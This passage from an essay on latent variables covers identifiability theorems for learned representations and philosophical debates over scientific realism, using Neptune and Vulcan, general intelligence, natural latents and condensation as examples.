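The theorem assumes independent Gaussian latents that all have the same correlation ρ between successive steps, and a representation with as many numbers as there are latents. When the training objective is at its optimum, the learned variables are a rotation of the true ones (possibly with a reflection), however nonlinear the mixing was. This is because curved functions of the latents are less correlated between steps than linear ones. If ρ is 0.9, a linear function has a correlation of 0.9, a purely quadratic one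 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.73. Training for similarity between steps therefore removes the spiral and leaves only the rotation. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent latents, unchanging distributions and additive noise, only those with Gaussian latents give this guarantee.

If a robot's objective depends only on distances between states, it will choose exactly the same actions whether it plans with the rotated variables or the true ones. But a penalty for moving the knife depends on one particular direction in the state space, so the robot's overseers would have to find that direction before they could apply the penalty.

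Zheng and colleagues' DSReg uses sparsity to remove the rotation. They define a latent's footprint as the set of observables that it ever affects, and assume that no two latents have the same footprint, though one footprint can overlap or contain another. They also assume that the effects of different latents on an observable don't cancel in a fixed proportion across all states. This excludes an observable that depends linearly on two latents, because the two effects would always have the same ratio. Given LeJEPA's rotated variables, DSReg searches for the further rotation that leaves the fewest links between latents and observables. They prove that this recovers every latent, up to order and sign.

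Raw pixels can easily violate the assumption about footprints. If a cup can stand anywhere in the picture, its position and its colour can each affect every pixel, so they have the same footprint. The method would need other observables, or features extracted from the image, that depend on only one of the two.

*TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) uses time and labelled conditions instead. It assumes that an invertible function turns the latents into observations, that each latent depends on earlier ones plus independent noise, and that these dependences vary enough between conditions. A representation that satisfies the corresponding independence constraints then recovers the latents up to their order and a strictly monotonic transformation of each. If a latent were temperature, the system could learn which of two moments was hotter but not by how many degrees. The latents can be non-Gaussian,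 but someone has to label the conditions during training.

### How far the theorems reach

Simulations that satisfy the theory's assumptions support it well. Klindt and colleagues recovered up to 2,048 latents with an R² above 0.999, and 4,096 after they used more data in each training step. They then trained LeJEPA on images of a simulated two-joint robot arm. R² reached 0.95 when they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process that the theorem describes, but never exceeded 0.5 when the angles came from a trained controller moving the arm towards goals. The arm and renderer were the same in both cases, but the goal-directed movement broke several assumptions at once. An AI system that acts for a purpose will usually generate data like the controller's.

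The number of latents is another assumption. In a test with eight true latents, a representation with fewer than eight dimensions kept some of the latents and lost the rest. Klindt and colleagues could estimate the right number from how evenly variance was spread across the learned variables in the two settings they tried. This check may not work in other settings, and some programs with the wrong number of latents still predict well on benchmarks.

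Reizinger and colleagues argue in a position paper that identifiability theory is too far from practice. One of their examples is SimCLR, which learns by matching altered copies of the same image. A 2021 theorem showed that SimCLR could recover latents, assuming that the alterations are small shifts equally likely in every direction. Real training relies on large crops, which can cut an object out of the picture. Most identifiability theorems also assume infinite data and training that reaches the best possible solution, and they leave out the effects of a network's starting values and architecture. Reizinger and colleagues call for a theory that starts from data as they are, which they name singular identifiability theory.

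The later LeJEPA theorem, which Klindt and Balestriero also worked on, meets part of this demand. One version covers training that only approximately succeeds, with an error bound that grows gradually, but the theorem doesn't show how much data a system needs. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) treats estimation from finite, noisy samples as a separate problem. Even with linear mixing, its method requires the causal graph and the target of each intervention in advance, and a system that has just begun to suspect a hidden variable would know neither.

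Better estimation would not remove the need for assumptions about the latents. Klindt and colleagues accept that observations alone can't show whether the world's latents are Gaussian, and add that the same is true of the opposite assumption in independent component analysis. A system that uses either method has to bring the assumption with it. (Natural latents rely on a different kind of condition, which concerns how a latent relates to the observables.)

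All these theorems also presuppose that latents of the assumed form exist. They show which latent a system would find if there were one, not that the system should suppose one. If direct effects between four exam scores happened to produce the same correlations as a single ability would, a factor analysis that assumes one ability would still yield loadings for it. Data from more students would make those loadings more precise even though no such ability exists.

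## Does predictive success justify belief in a hidden thing?

Nineteenth-century astronomers twice inferred an unseen planet from an error in their predictions. They found Neptune the first time, but the second time they spent decades looking for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

In 1821 Alexis Bouvard tried to derive the orbit of Uranus from Newton's law of gravity and could not match the recorded positions. *The Hunt for Vulcan* (Levenson, 2016) lists the explanations that the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier later considered: a resisting ether, a giant moon, a collision with a comet, a flaw in Newton's law and an undiscovered planet. Le Verrier settled on the planet and calculated where it had to be. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at that part of the sky and found Neptune. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024)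 reports that Neptune was within 1° of the predicted position.

Le Verrier predicted Neptune's direction correctly but overestimated its distance and mass. He calculated that the planet was 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and had 36 times the Earth's mass. The true figures are about 30 and 17. Smith explains in *Closing the Loop* that the data on Uranus could not determine both the mass and the distance. They did determine the direction, because Uranus overtook Neptune in 1821, partway through the observations, and Neptune pulled Uranus forward before that date and back after it.

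In 1859 Le Verrier found a similar error for Mercury. Its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves around the Sun by 565 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but the known planets accounted for only 527. Le Verrier proposed that a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit caused the other 38, which Simon Newcomb later corrected to 43. Several people reported seeing the proposed planet, named Vulcan. But it did not cross the Sun when Le Verrier said it might, and photographs showed that the most credible sighting was a sunspot. In November 1915, Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

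### What could have told the two planets apart

The errors themselves did not show whether a hidden planet was the cause. Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who held that nothing about a single disagreement between theory and experiment marks it as important. A score such as BIC would not have helped either, because it would have favored adding Vulcan by a wide margin. Newcomb's 1895 figure for the missing motion was 43.4 arcseconds, give or take 2.1. If 2.1 is a standard error, any term that supplies the missing motion improves the log-likelihood by about 214 nats. A planet needs about seven parameters, six for its orbit and one for its mass, and BIC's penalty for them at 1,000 observations is 24 nats.

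That score covers only the data used to calculate it, and astronomers had other data. Le Verrier estimated that a planet halfway between Mercury and the Sun would need about Mercury's mass. PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* quotes his worry that people should have seen such a body during a total eclipse. So there was already evidence against Vulcan when he proposed it, whereas nothing comparable counted against a faint planet beyond Uranus. Le Verrier suggested asteroids instead of a single planet, and later gave Vulcan a more steeply tilted orbit after astronomers failed to see a predicted transit, so the hypothesis survived by becoming harder to check.

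Under Smith's general test, a proposed source must have a confirmed effect besides the one it was invented to explain. Neptune passed, since its visible disk was nearly the predicted size and it also affected Saturn's motion. In 1895, Newcomb reviewed the proposed sources of Mercury's anomaly and rejected them all, many because they would have disturbed the other inner planets too much.

Changing the law instead of adding a planet was no safer. Asaph Hall suggested in 1894 that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than 2, and Newcomb used this correction in tables of the planets. It fitted all four inner planets within the errors of the time. In 1903 Ernest Brown showed that the Moon's motion ruled it out, and later measurements of the planets counted against it too. Smith gives the figures, in arcseconds per century:

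| Planet | Unexplained by Newton's law | Hall's exponent | General relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.1 | 43.4 | 43.0 |
| Venus | 8.4 ± 4.8 | 17.0 | 8.6 |
| Earth | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Mars | 1.4 | 5.6 | 1.4 |

Hall chose the exponent to fit Mercury, so its success there is no evidence for it. Einstein had no number to adjust.

### Would success otherwise be a miracle?

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, including what they say about things nobody can observe. Their main argument comes from Hilary Putnam, who said that the success of science would be a miracle if realism were false. If there were no electrons, for example, it would be a remarkable coincidence that calculations about them work so well. A learner that followed this reasoning would believe in a latent once a hypothesis that included it had predicted something new, as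 the glider hypothesis did for the third sensor. Most realists don't apply the argument to theories adjusted to fit known facts, so it would not support belief in Hall's exponent.

Bas van Fraassen replied that success needs no such explanation. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones that remain are successful, just as surviving species are well adapted. This explains why the theories in use have worked so far, but it may not explain why a particular theory correctly predicts a kind of event that nobody had tested it on.

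Another objection is that the miracle argument ignores base rates. Suppose a system tries 1,000 candidate latents, of which ten are real. All ten improve its predictions, but so do 10% of the others, by luck or because they stand in for something else. Then 109 candidates succeed, and only about 9% of those are real. Magnus and Callender's *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* discusses this objection to both the miracle argument and its best-known rival, the pessimistic induction. Nobody knows what share of all possible theories is true, so neither argument can establish how likely a successful theory is to be true.

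More evidence about a particular latent can make up for a low base rate. If the 109 successful candidates face a second test with the same error rate, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, about half of those that pass will be real. After a third such test, 91% will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* gives Ian Hacking's example of small dense bodies in blood platelets, which show up under both light and electron microscopes although the two work by different physical processes. Henri Poincaré accepted atoms after Jean Perrin found that estimates of their number from quite different processes agreed. The tests have to be independent, though, and they may not be, because scientists often calibrate a new instrument until it agrees with an old one.

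### Successful theories that were false

In 1981, Larry Laudan challenged the link between success and truth by listing theories that had once succeeded and are now considered false. They included theories that posited phlogiston, a substance released by burning; caloric, a fluid that made up heat; and the ether, a medium that carried light waves. Laudan claimed that for every successful past theory whose central terms refer to something real, there were half a dozen whose terms do not. The pessimistic induction is the inference from this record that today's theories will probably be considered false too.

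The six-to-one ratio is hard to take seriously, because Laudan did not say how to count theories or how much success a theory needs to qualify. His list also includes the doctrine of the four humours, which never had evidence comparable to that for modern medicine. But a few good cases, such as the ether, are enough to show that a theory can predict well while being wrong about what exists.

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos replied that realists should believe only the parts of a theory that produced its successes. Newton's figure for the speed of sound was about 15% too low, and Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected it using caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid. His correction works without that claim because it depends on sound compressing air too quickly for heat to escape, which physicists still accept. Kyle Stanford objected that this sorting relies on hindsight, because philosophers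 credit the success to whichever parts survived. Psillos answered that one can trace how a theory reached a prediction without knowing what replaced it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*.

A learner can remove each latent variable in turn and see which predictions get worse, without waiting for a better theory. For Laplace's correction to Newton's formula for the speed of sound, this test would show that the model needs a quantity of heat, but not whether heat is a fluid or the motion of molecules.

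### Believing only in the structure

John Worrall proposed in 1989 that realists should stop claiming to know what hidden things are and believe only in the relations among them. Poincaré had already given the main example. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how much light a surface reflects (about 4% for light that strikes ordinary glass head-on) by assuming that light is a vibration in the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, which describes light as electric and magnetic fields, gives the same equations. Physicists no longer believe in the ether, but Fresnel was right about the relations. A learner with this view would expect to keep its equations when it changed its view of what exists, and would put little trust in its labels for the variables.

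The history of gravity supports only part of this. Newton's equations survive in general relativity as a very good approximation for weak, steady gravity. But Smith points out that the particular things astronomers discovered using those equations have survived too. Neptune is still what disturbs Uranus's orbit, although physicists now describe gravity quite differently.

Max Newman raised a more serious difficulty in 1928 in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. Bertrand Russell had held that people know only the structure of the external world, and Newman objected that this amounts to knowing almost nothing. Suppose a theory concerns three hidden things, a, b and c, and says only that some relation links one to a second, links the second to the third, and holds in no other case. Logicians treat any set of ordered pairs as a relation. Three things give nine ordered pairs, counting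 each thing paired with itself, and therefore 2⁹ = 512 relations. Six of these have the required structure, such as the set containing just (a, b) and (b, c). The same is true of any three things, so the theory is true as long as there are three things for it to be about.

Adding observations makes less difference than one might expect. In its Ramsey form, a small piece of Hempel's phosphorus theory is that there is a property X such that whatever glows has X, and whatever has X smells of garlic. If there are three lumps of material and any set of lumps counts as a property, there are eight candidates for X. For the lumps below, two candidates satisfy both conditions.

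| Lump | Glows | Smells of garlic | X, first option | X, second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| b | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| c | No | No | No | No |

If lump c glowed without smelling of garlic, no choice of X would work. So the claim that X exists is true exactly when every glowing lump smells of garlic, which anyone can check without mentioning X. In general, if a theory gets its observable consequences right and there are enough things in the world, some hidden relation with the right structure will nearly always exist. (This trivial truth causes trouble again when people ask an AI system what its variables represent.)

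Newman anticipated the reply that only relations that matter, such as causal ones, should count. He objected that anyone who can say which relations matter already knows more than structure. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, argues that the result depends on what Russell meant. If we know only that some relations or other satisfy the theory, we know no more than how many things there are. But knowing the structure of the relations that actually hold between things is far from trivial, even though it leaves open which things they are. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, also denies that the charge of triviality shows that structural claims are uninformative.

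A learner can avoid the trivial version by fixing in advance how it decides whether a lump has X, and by requiring the same X to predict what happens when someone heats the lump. The next lump could then prove the learner wrong. If the learner may instead choose X after it has seen all the lumps, X can't fail unless the observable rule fails.

### Believing in what one can use

Ian Hacking thought that philosophers had paid too much attention to theories and too little to experiments. He became convinced that electrons exist when he learned that physicists looking for quarks had sprayed electrons onto a tiny metal ball to change its charge. The physicists were using electrons as tools rather than testing a theory about them, and that works only if electrons have the effects the physicists rely on. The scientists in the glider example would be in the same position if they learned to build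 gliders by hand and used them to set off sensor B whenever they liked.

This entity realism holds up well when theories change, since people with different theories of the electron can use the same spray. But it is not obvious that anyone can believe in electrons while doubting every theory about them, because physicists need a theory to know what they are spraying. Manipulation can also succeed when the description is wrong. Engineers who believed in caloric, for example, moved heat quite reliably. Astronomers could not move Neptune or Vulcan, so they could not have used this rule to judge whether either existed. Under the same rule, a learner that only observes would have no reason to believe in any of its latents.

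### Theories that agree on every observation

Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. Le Verrier's prediction for Mercury followed from Newton's law and a list of the bodies in the solar system, so its failure showed only that at least one of them was wrong. W. V. Quine went further and argued that theories can conflict while agreeing on every possible observation. In Newton's physics, for example, every measurement would be the same whether the whole universe was at rest or drifting steadily in one direction.

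Evidence can help decide between some rival theories. Stars in the outer parts of spiral galaxies orbit faster than the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute this to dark matter, while some propose changing the law of gravity. Lahav and Massimi (2014), in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*, compare this choice to the one between Neptune and Vulcan. *Dark Matter* (2024) reports that no convincing change to gravity has reproduced all the anomalies, which is why most of the field looks for matter. This is a reason to prefer dark matter today, and better instruments may settle the question. No instrument could measure the speed of the drifting universe, but no prediction uses that speed either, so a learner can leave the variable out.

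Many realists also argue that when theories fit the data equally well, we should believe the one that explains the data best. Van Fraassen objected that the best available theory may be "the best of a bad lot". In 1890, an astronomer trying to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit could have chosen between an unseen planet, a ring of asteroids and a misshapen Sun. All three were wrong, and nobody had yet thought of the right explanation. A learner that divides all its probability among the models it has thought of will make this mistake with great confidence, so it should keep some probability for models it has not considered.

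Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism separates accepting a theory from believing it. Scientists who accept a theory work with it, plan experiments around it and believe what it implies about observable things, but they need not believe the rest. The argument is that believing the rest adds a risk of error without adding any observable predictions. A learner could do the same by using a latent variable in its calculations while holding no opinion about whether it exists.

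For van Fraassen, "observable" means what people could perceive with their unaided senses under good conditions. A constructive empiricist can therefore believe in Neptune, because someone could travel there and look. An AI system whose observables are its sensor readings would have to be stricter and might hold no opinion about planets. Limiting belief to observables is also less cautious than it sounds, because believing that a theory fits all observable events, including future and unrecorded ones, already goes well beyond the data. And whenever the system gains a sensor, it must form beliefs about things it had previously declined to judge.

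### Patterns that predictions need

Daniel Dennett used the Game of Life to argue that people need not choose between calling something a hidden thing and calling it a useful fiction. To find where a lone glider will be after 100 steps, someone could update a 40-by-40 patch of cells 100 times, which takes 160,000 calculations, or add 25 to each of the glider's coordinates. Dennett called things like gliders "real patterns", because someone who refused to mention them would miss something true about the grid, even though it contains only cells.

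James Ladyman and Don Ross apply this to the whole of science. In Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up*, to exist is to be a pattern we cannot do without in generalisations that predict, explain and extend to new cases. Tables, temperatures and electrons all qualify, each at its own scale. A gas of many particles has a temperature, though no single particle does. A learner can apply this view fairly directly by treating a latent variable as real if leaving it out would make predictions worse or much harder to compute.

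One objection to the rule is that a faster computer could predict the Game of Life without using gliders, and whether gliders exist shouldn't depend on the speed of our computers. Ladyman replies that people choose which questions to ask, but the world determines which simplified descriptions work. Ladyman also warns against relying too heavily on Dennett's example, because the Game of Life has only one kind of data, whereas real things can be detected in several kinds. Temperature, for example, affects the length of a metal rod, the colour of a flame and the speed of a chemical reaction. Vulcan would have failed a requirement for several kinds of evidence, since the only measurement that supported it was the one that had suggested it.

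### Does general intelligence exist?

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether the factors in their models are real. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which Spearman attributed to a general intelligence factor, g. In 1948 Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl distinguished two meanings such a term can have. An intervening variable only summarises relations among observables, as specific gravity summarises weight and volume. A hypothetical construct is a supposed thing or process with properties beyond the data that suggested it, so it could turn out not to exist, which an intervening variable cannot.

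By the same distinction, Newcomb's correction for Mercury was an intervening variable as long as it served only to make the tables accurate, while Vulcan was a hypothetical construct. If g, the general factor in intelligence testing, is just a weighted average of test scores, it certainly exists and may help predict how people will do at school or work, but it does not explain why the scores are correlated. If g is something in people that produces the scores, it could explain the correlations, but a good fit would not be enough to show that it exists.

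Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how the correlations could arise without a single ability. In his model, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests are correlated because their samples overlap. If one test uses a share p of the elements and another uses a share q, their correlation is about √(pq). Suppose four exams use 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the elements. The correlation between the first two is then √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72, and all six correlations match those of the earlier example, in which one ability had loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The three tetrad products are therefore equal too.

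Coaching students could distinguish the two explanations, but more exam results from uncoached students would not. If coaching works by raising one general ability, gains on the four exams, measured in standard deviations, should be in the ratio 9:8:7:6. If it improves some of Thomson's elements, the ratio will depend on which elements it improves.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in 2003 that psychologists cannot avoid the question of whether g exists by calling it a convenient summary. Their models treat each score as an imperfect measurement, and a measurement can be wrong only if the thing being measured exists. In these models, g also produces the scores. A variable that only summarizes others depends on them instead, as when a rise in income raises someone's socioeconomic status.

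Psychologists usually fit latent-variable models to differences between people. This limits what realists can claim, because such data do not show that the same variable operates inside each person. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, so a single "typing skill" variable may account well for both speed and accuracy across a group. But when one typist speeds up, that typist makes more mistakes. If an AI system learned the variable from group data and told a typist to go faster to improve accuracy, the typist would become less accurate.

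## When will two learners posit the same variables?

Two learners can agree on every prediction and still disagree about hidden variables, like the psychologists who explained the same exam results by different pairs of abilities. Quine argued that whole theories can differ in this way. In practice, though, people share many concepts. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell point out that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples, so they must mostly work out the possible meanings before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to find out when one learner can be sure that another learner's latents contain its own. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, also from 2025, addresses a similar question about whole systems of latents.

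### Mediators determine redundant variables

Wentworth and Lorell assume that two learners, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, each of which may be a large collection of readings. Each learner also has a latent that mediates between the observables, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. Alice's latent is translatable if it is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out hers. Alice wants this to hold whichever mediator Bob uses.

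The other condition they need is redundancy. A latent is redundant over several observables if each one alone suffices to determine it. In a photo of a bike, for example, almost any small patch of the frame reveals the bike's colour. In symbols, a redundant latent R satisfies

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. To see why, let M be a mediator and R a redundant latent, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). The observables X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Let p be the probability, given M, that R has some particular value r. The probability that both functions give r is p, because they always agree, and also p × p, because they are independent given M. So p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1. Since this holds for every value r, M determines R.

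A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent.

Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's mediator exactly when her latent is natural. If it is natural, it is redundant, so any mediator Bob uses determines it. For the converse, suppose Alice's latent is a mediator that is a function of Bob's latent whichever mediator he uses. He could use X₁, which is itself a mediator because X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known. X₁ must then determine Alice's latent. Bob could equally well use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and so natural. If Bob's latent is also natural, each is a function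 of the other, and the two learners have the same variable under different labels.

The theorem puts no limit on how hard it would be to extract the temperature from Bob's latent, which could contain the temperature and the position of every molecule lumped together. Redundancy is the only condition on Alice's latent that the translation needs. Her latent must also mediate only because a constant, which is a function of everything, would otherwise qualify.

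### Two batches of coin flips

Real latents rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell define an error for each condition. The redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains about a latent after seeing one of the observables. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given the latent. They prove that, given a mediator, the uncertainty about a redundant latent is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

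In one example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, with every bias equally likely at the start. The bias is an exact mediator, because the two batches are independent once it is known. The redundant latent is the median of the first batch, which is heads if most of the flips are heads. The second batch usually has the same median, but knowing the second batch still leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The batches have much chance of disagreeing only if the bias is within about 0.03 of a half, which has a probability of 0.06, and in that range the uncertainty is at most one bit, so the average is at most about 0.06 bits.

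By the theorem, the bias then determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch gives its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound drops to 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

So the median translates well, but it is a long way from being a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one of them. Carol could instead record the proportion of heads in the first batch, rounded into bands:

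| Latent | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Proportion of heads, in 10 bands | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Proportion of heads, in 100 bands | 2.8 | Under 0.1 |

Narrower bands explain more of what the batches share, but are harder to recover from the other batch. Longer batches allow finer rounding but also have more in common, so the trade-off remains. *Natural Latents* describes the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls. For a coin, at least, that description is accurate only if an error of half a bit or more counts as small.

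### What the guarantee assumes

An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine the same quantity and are independent given that quantity. Many correlated pairs don't meet this condition. Suppose two sensors each read 0 or 1 equally often and agree 90% of the time. The only quantity that each sensor determines is a constant, which explains none of their 0.53 bits of shared information. The first sensor's reading would explain all of it, but the second sensor's reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first.

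The glider has a similar problem. In the toy model it mediates perfectly between sensors A and B, but when A fires there is only about a 10% chance that a glider is responsible. A's reading leaves a third of the original uncertainty about the glider. That is only about 0.0005 bits per timestep, because gliders are so rare. A bound in bits can therefore be very small for a rare hazard even when much of the uncertainty about the hazard remains. If each sensor were a camera that showed the surrounding cells, a picture from either end would show the glider, and the glider would be close to natural.

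The bounds tolerate errors in mediation and redundancy, but they require Alice and Bob to assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables, and they can fail if the two disagree even slightly. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two copies of a million-bit file, and every file is equally likely. Alice is certain that the copies match, while Bob allows one chance in 1,000 that the second is an unrelated random file. If the copies do match, Bob's predictions are worse than Alice's by only 0.0014 bits. Now suppose Alice uses the first copy as her latent and Bob uses the second. In Alice's model, the second copy determines the first. In Bob's model, it leaves about 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the first, because a thousandth of the time he would have to guess a million bits. Alice's latent is therefore far from being a function of Bob's, even though their predictions are nearly the same. Wentworth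 has acknowledged that the theorems aren't always robust to small disagreements about predictions, and says that a version based on the lengths of programs is.

Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. If an AI system and a person predict equally well where the cups on a table will be, they can both have a natural latent for a cup's position, even if the system is far better at predicting chemistry. The person would have no such guarantee in chemistry.

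The two learners also have to divide the observables in the same way. Suppose a camera in each of two rooms takes a picture every morning and every evening. Each picture shows the colour of the room's walls, which are red or white, and the weather outside, which is sunny or cloudy. The two wall colours, the morning weather and the evening weather are all independent, and each is equally likely to take either value. If Alice sorts one day's pictures by room, her two piles share the morning and evening weather. If Bob sorts the same pictures by time of day, his two piles share the wall colours. Each latent is exactly natural for its own piles, but neither gives any information about the other.

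### Condensation

Condensation does not require picking a single division. Eisenstat starts from a list of "given variables". Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) suggests reading these as questions that a learner may have to answer. Demski compares the theory to an information desk with a set of notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The theory scores the set of notebooks only by how much text the clerk has to fetch, so there is no penalty for storing more notebooks.

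The notebooks are the latents. There is one for every non-empty subset of the questions, though many may be blank, and the latents that carry a question's tag must together be enough to answer it. For a set of questions Q, the conditioned score is

score(Q) = Σ H(Y_S | all Y_T with T larger than S and containing it),

where H is entropy, Y_S is the latent for subset S, and the sum runs over every S that overlaps Q. The conditioning is there because the clerk who fetches Y_S always fetches those other notebooks too, and can use them to read it. A notebook on fluid mechanics can be shorter if the clerk also has the one on differential equations.

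The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers, since the clerk has to fetch enough information to give them. If the score equals the joint entropy for every possible Q, the condensation is perfect.

The four pictures have a perfect condensation. It stores each room's wall colour in a latent shared by the two pictures of that room, and the weather at each time in a latent shared by the two pictures taken at that time. The table compares the number of bits fetched under this condensation and under two cruder ways of storing the same pictures.

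| Organisation | One picture | Both pictures of one room | All four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate notebook for each picture | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| One notebook for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Notebooks for wall colours and weather | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Joint entropy | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Ordinary compression optimizes only the last column, where one big notebook does as well as four meaningful ones. The other columns force the information into separate concepts.

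A condensation is perfect if it meets two conditions, which resemble redundancy and mediation. First, each latent must be computable from any one of the given variables it contributes to, just as any picture of a room shows the colour of its walls. Second, given the latents for all larger subsets of the variables that contain its own subset, a latent must be independent of every other latent except those for smaller subsets inside its own.

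Eisenstat's exact agreement theorem (Theorem 5.15) applies when two learners have perfect condensations of the same given variables. If each learner's latent for a subset of those variables is bundled with its latents for all the larger subsets that contain it, each learner's bundle is a function of the other's. The individual latents need not match. For example, one learner might have two yes-or-no latents, t for all the questions and b for a few of them. A second learner could replace b with "whether b and t are equal" and still have a perfect score, because either can be computed from the other given t. Soft interventions left the same ambiguity unresolved when the cup's position was mixed with the hand's.

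When the scores are only nearly perfect, information that belongs in one latent can end up in neighbouring ones. Theorem 6.8 allows for this by using a somewhat wider bundle for the second learner. It bounds the remaining uncertainty about the first learner's bundle in terms of how far the latents depart from the independence that a perfect condensation would have.

Natural latents are a special case of condensation. If we put a natural latent over several observables in the notebook for all of them, and put each observable's remaining detail in a notebook of its own, we get a perfect condensation. An approximate natural latent gives an approximate condensation. The agreement theorem for natural latents therefore follows from Eisenstat's theorem.

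A perfect condensation in general yields something weaker than a natural latent. Taken together, the latents that contribute to more than one given variable mediate among the given variables. This collection can be recovered from the given variables when any one of them is left out, though perhaps not from each alone. For example, any three of the four pictures reveal both wall colours and the weather at both times, while a single picture reveals only one wall colour and the weather at one time. The collection is a natural latent in the full sense only if any structure shared by some of the variables is shared by all of them.

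### A lamp with two switches

Not all data can be condensed perfectly. Suppose a staircase has a switch at each end, and its lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Let X₁ and X₂ be the switches, which are independent and equally likely to be up or down, and let X₃ = X₁ XOR X₂ be the lamp. Any two of these variables determine the third, so their joint entropy is two bits. But any two are also independent, so you can't learn anything about one switch from the lamp unless you also see the other.

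In a perfect condensation, a latent shared by X₁ and X₂ would have to be a function of each. Two independent variables have only constant functions in common, so every shared latent is empty. Each variable therefore needs its own one-bit latent, and answering a question about all three takes three bits instead of two. A learner could reduce this to two bits by storing both switches in a shared latent, but then a question about one switch would also require reading two bits when it should require only one.

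Such cases occur in everyday life, since locks that need two keys and the check digits on bank cards work in a similar way. The lamp's causal structure is also clear. Condensation has trouble with it because it works by finding information that variables share, and these variables are related only when all three are taken together. Demski gives the general reason: interaction information can be negative. Here that means two of the variables share more information once the third is known.

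### Objections and repairs

Demski also doubts that condensation is a good model of thinking. It ignores how much computation is needed, so a notebook may hold an answer in a form that would take the clerk centuries to work out. This matters for agreement between real learners, because learners with slow computers and learners with fast ones might sensibly keep quite different notebooks.

Eisenstat's results also depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching every notebook with a matching tag. Demski finds both rules artificial and hard to justify except by the results they give. If the clerk could choose what to fetch, storing a separate compressed answer for each question would minimize retrieval, and there would be no shared concepts. Penalizing storage as well would bring shared concepts back, so Demski suggests a theory that trades storage off against retrieval.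 No such theory exists yet, and it's not obvious that two learners who weighed the two differently would still agree.

A second version of condensation replaces random variables with strings of bits, and it has trouble with biased coins. Demski's *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) notes that recording one flip takes a whole bit even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time, so a notebook about the bias saves no space unless the flips are first grouped into longer strings. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes the same flaw for a string in which 70% of the bits are 1s, and a possible repair in which the top notebook assigns probabilities to what the others contain. Demski instead suggests letting symbols have different lengths.

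Both theories also start with something the learners already share. Demski gives the readings of scientific instruments as an example of the given variables. Learners who agree on those variables may end up with the same abstract concepts, but learners who care about different questions may not, as when Alice and Bob sorted the pictures into different piles.

In 2026 Eisenstat proposed several ways to extend the theory. One is "almost perfect" condensation, which requires only that a latent can be recovered from enough of the variables it contributes to, rather than from each one. This suits cases such as a bag of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of two rolls and it takes many sums to estimate the bias of one die. If the latents also contribute to sufficiently different sets of variables, two learners' latents should match one to one. Without that condition, each latent of one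 learner should still be a function of a few of the other's.

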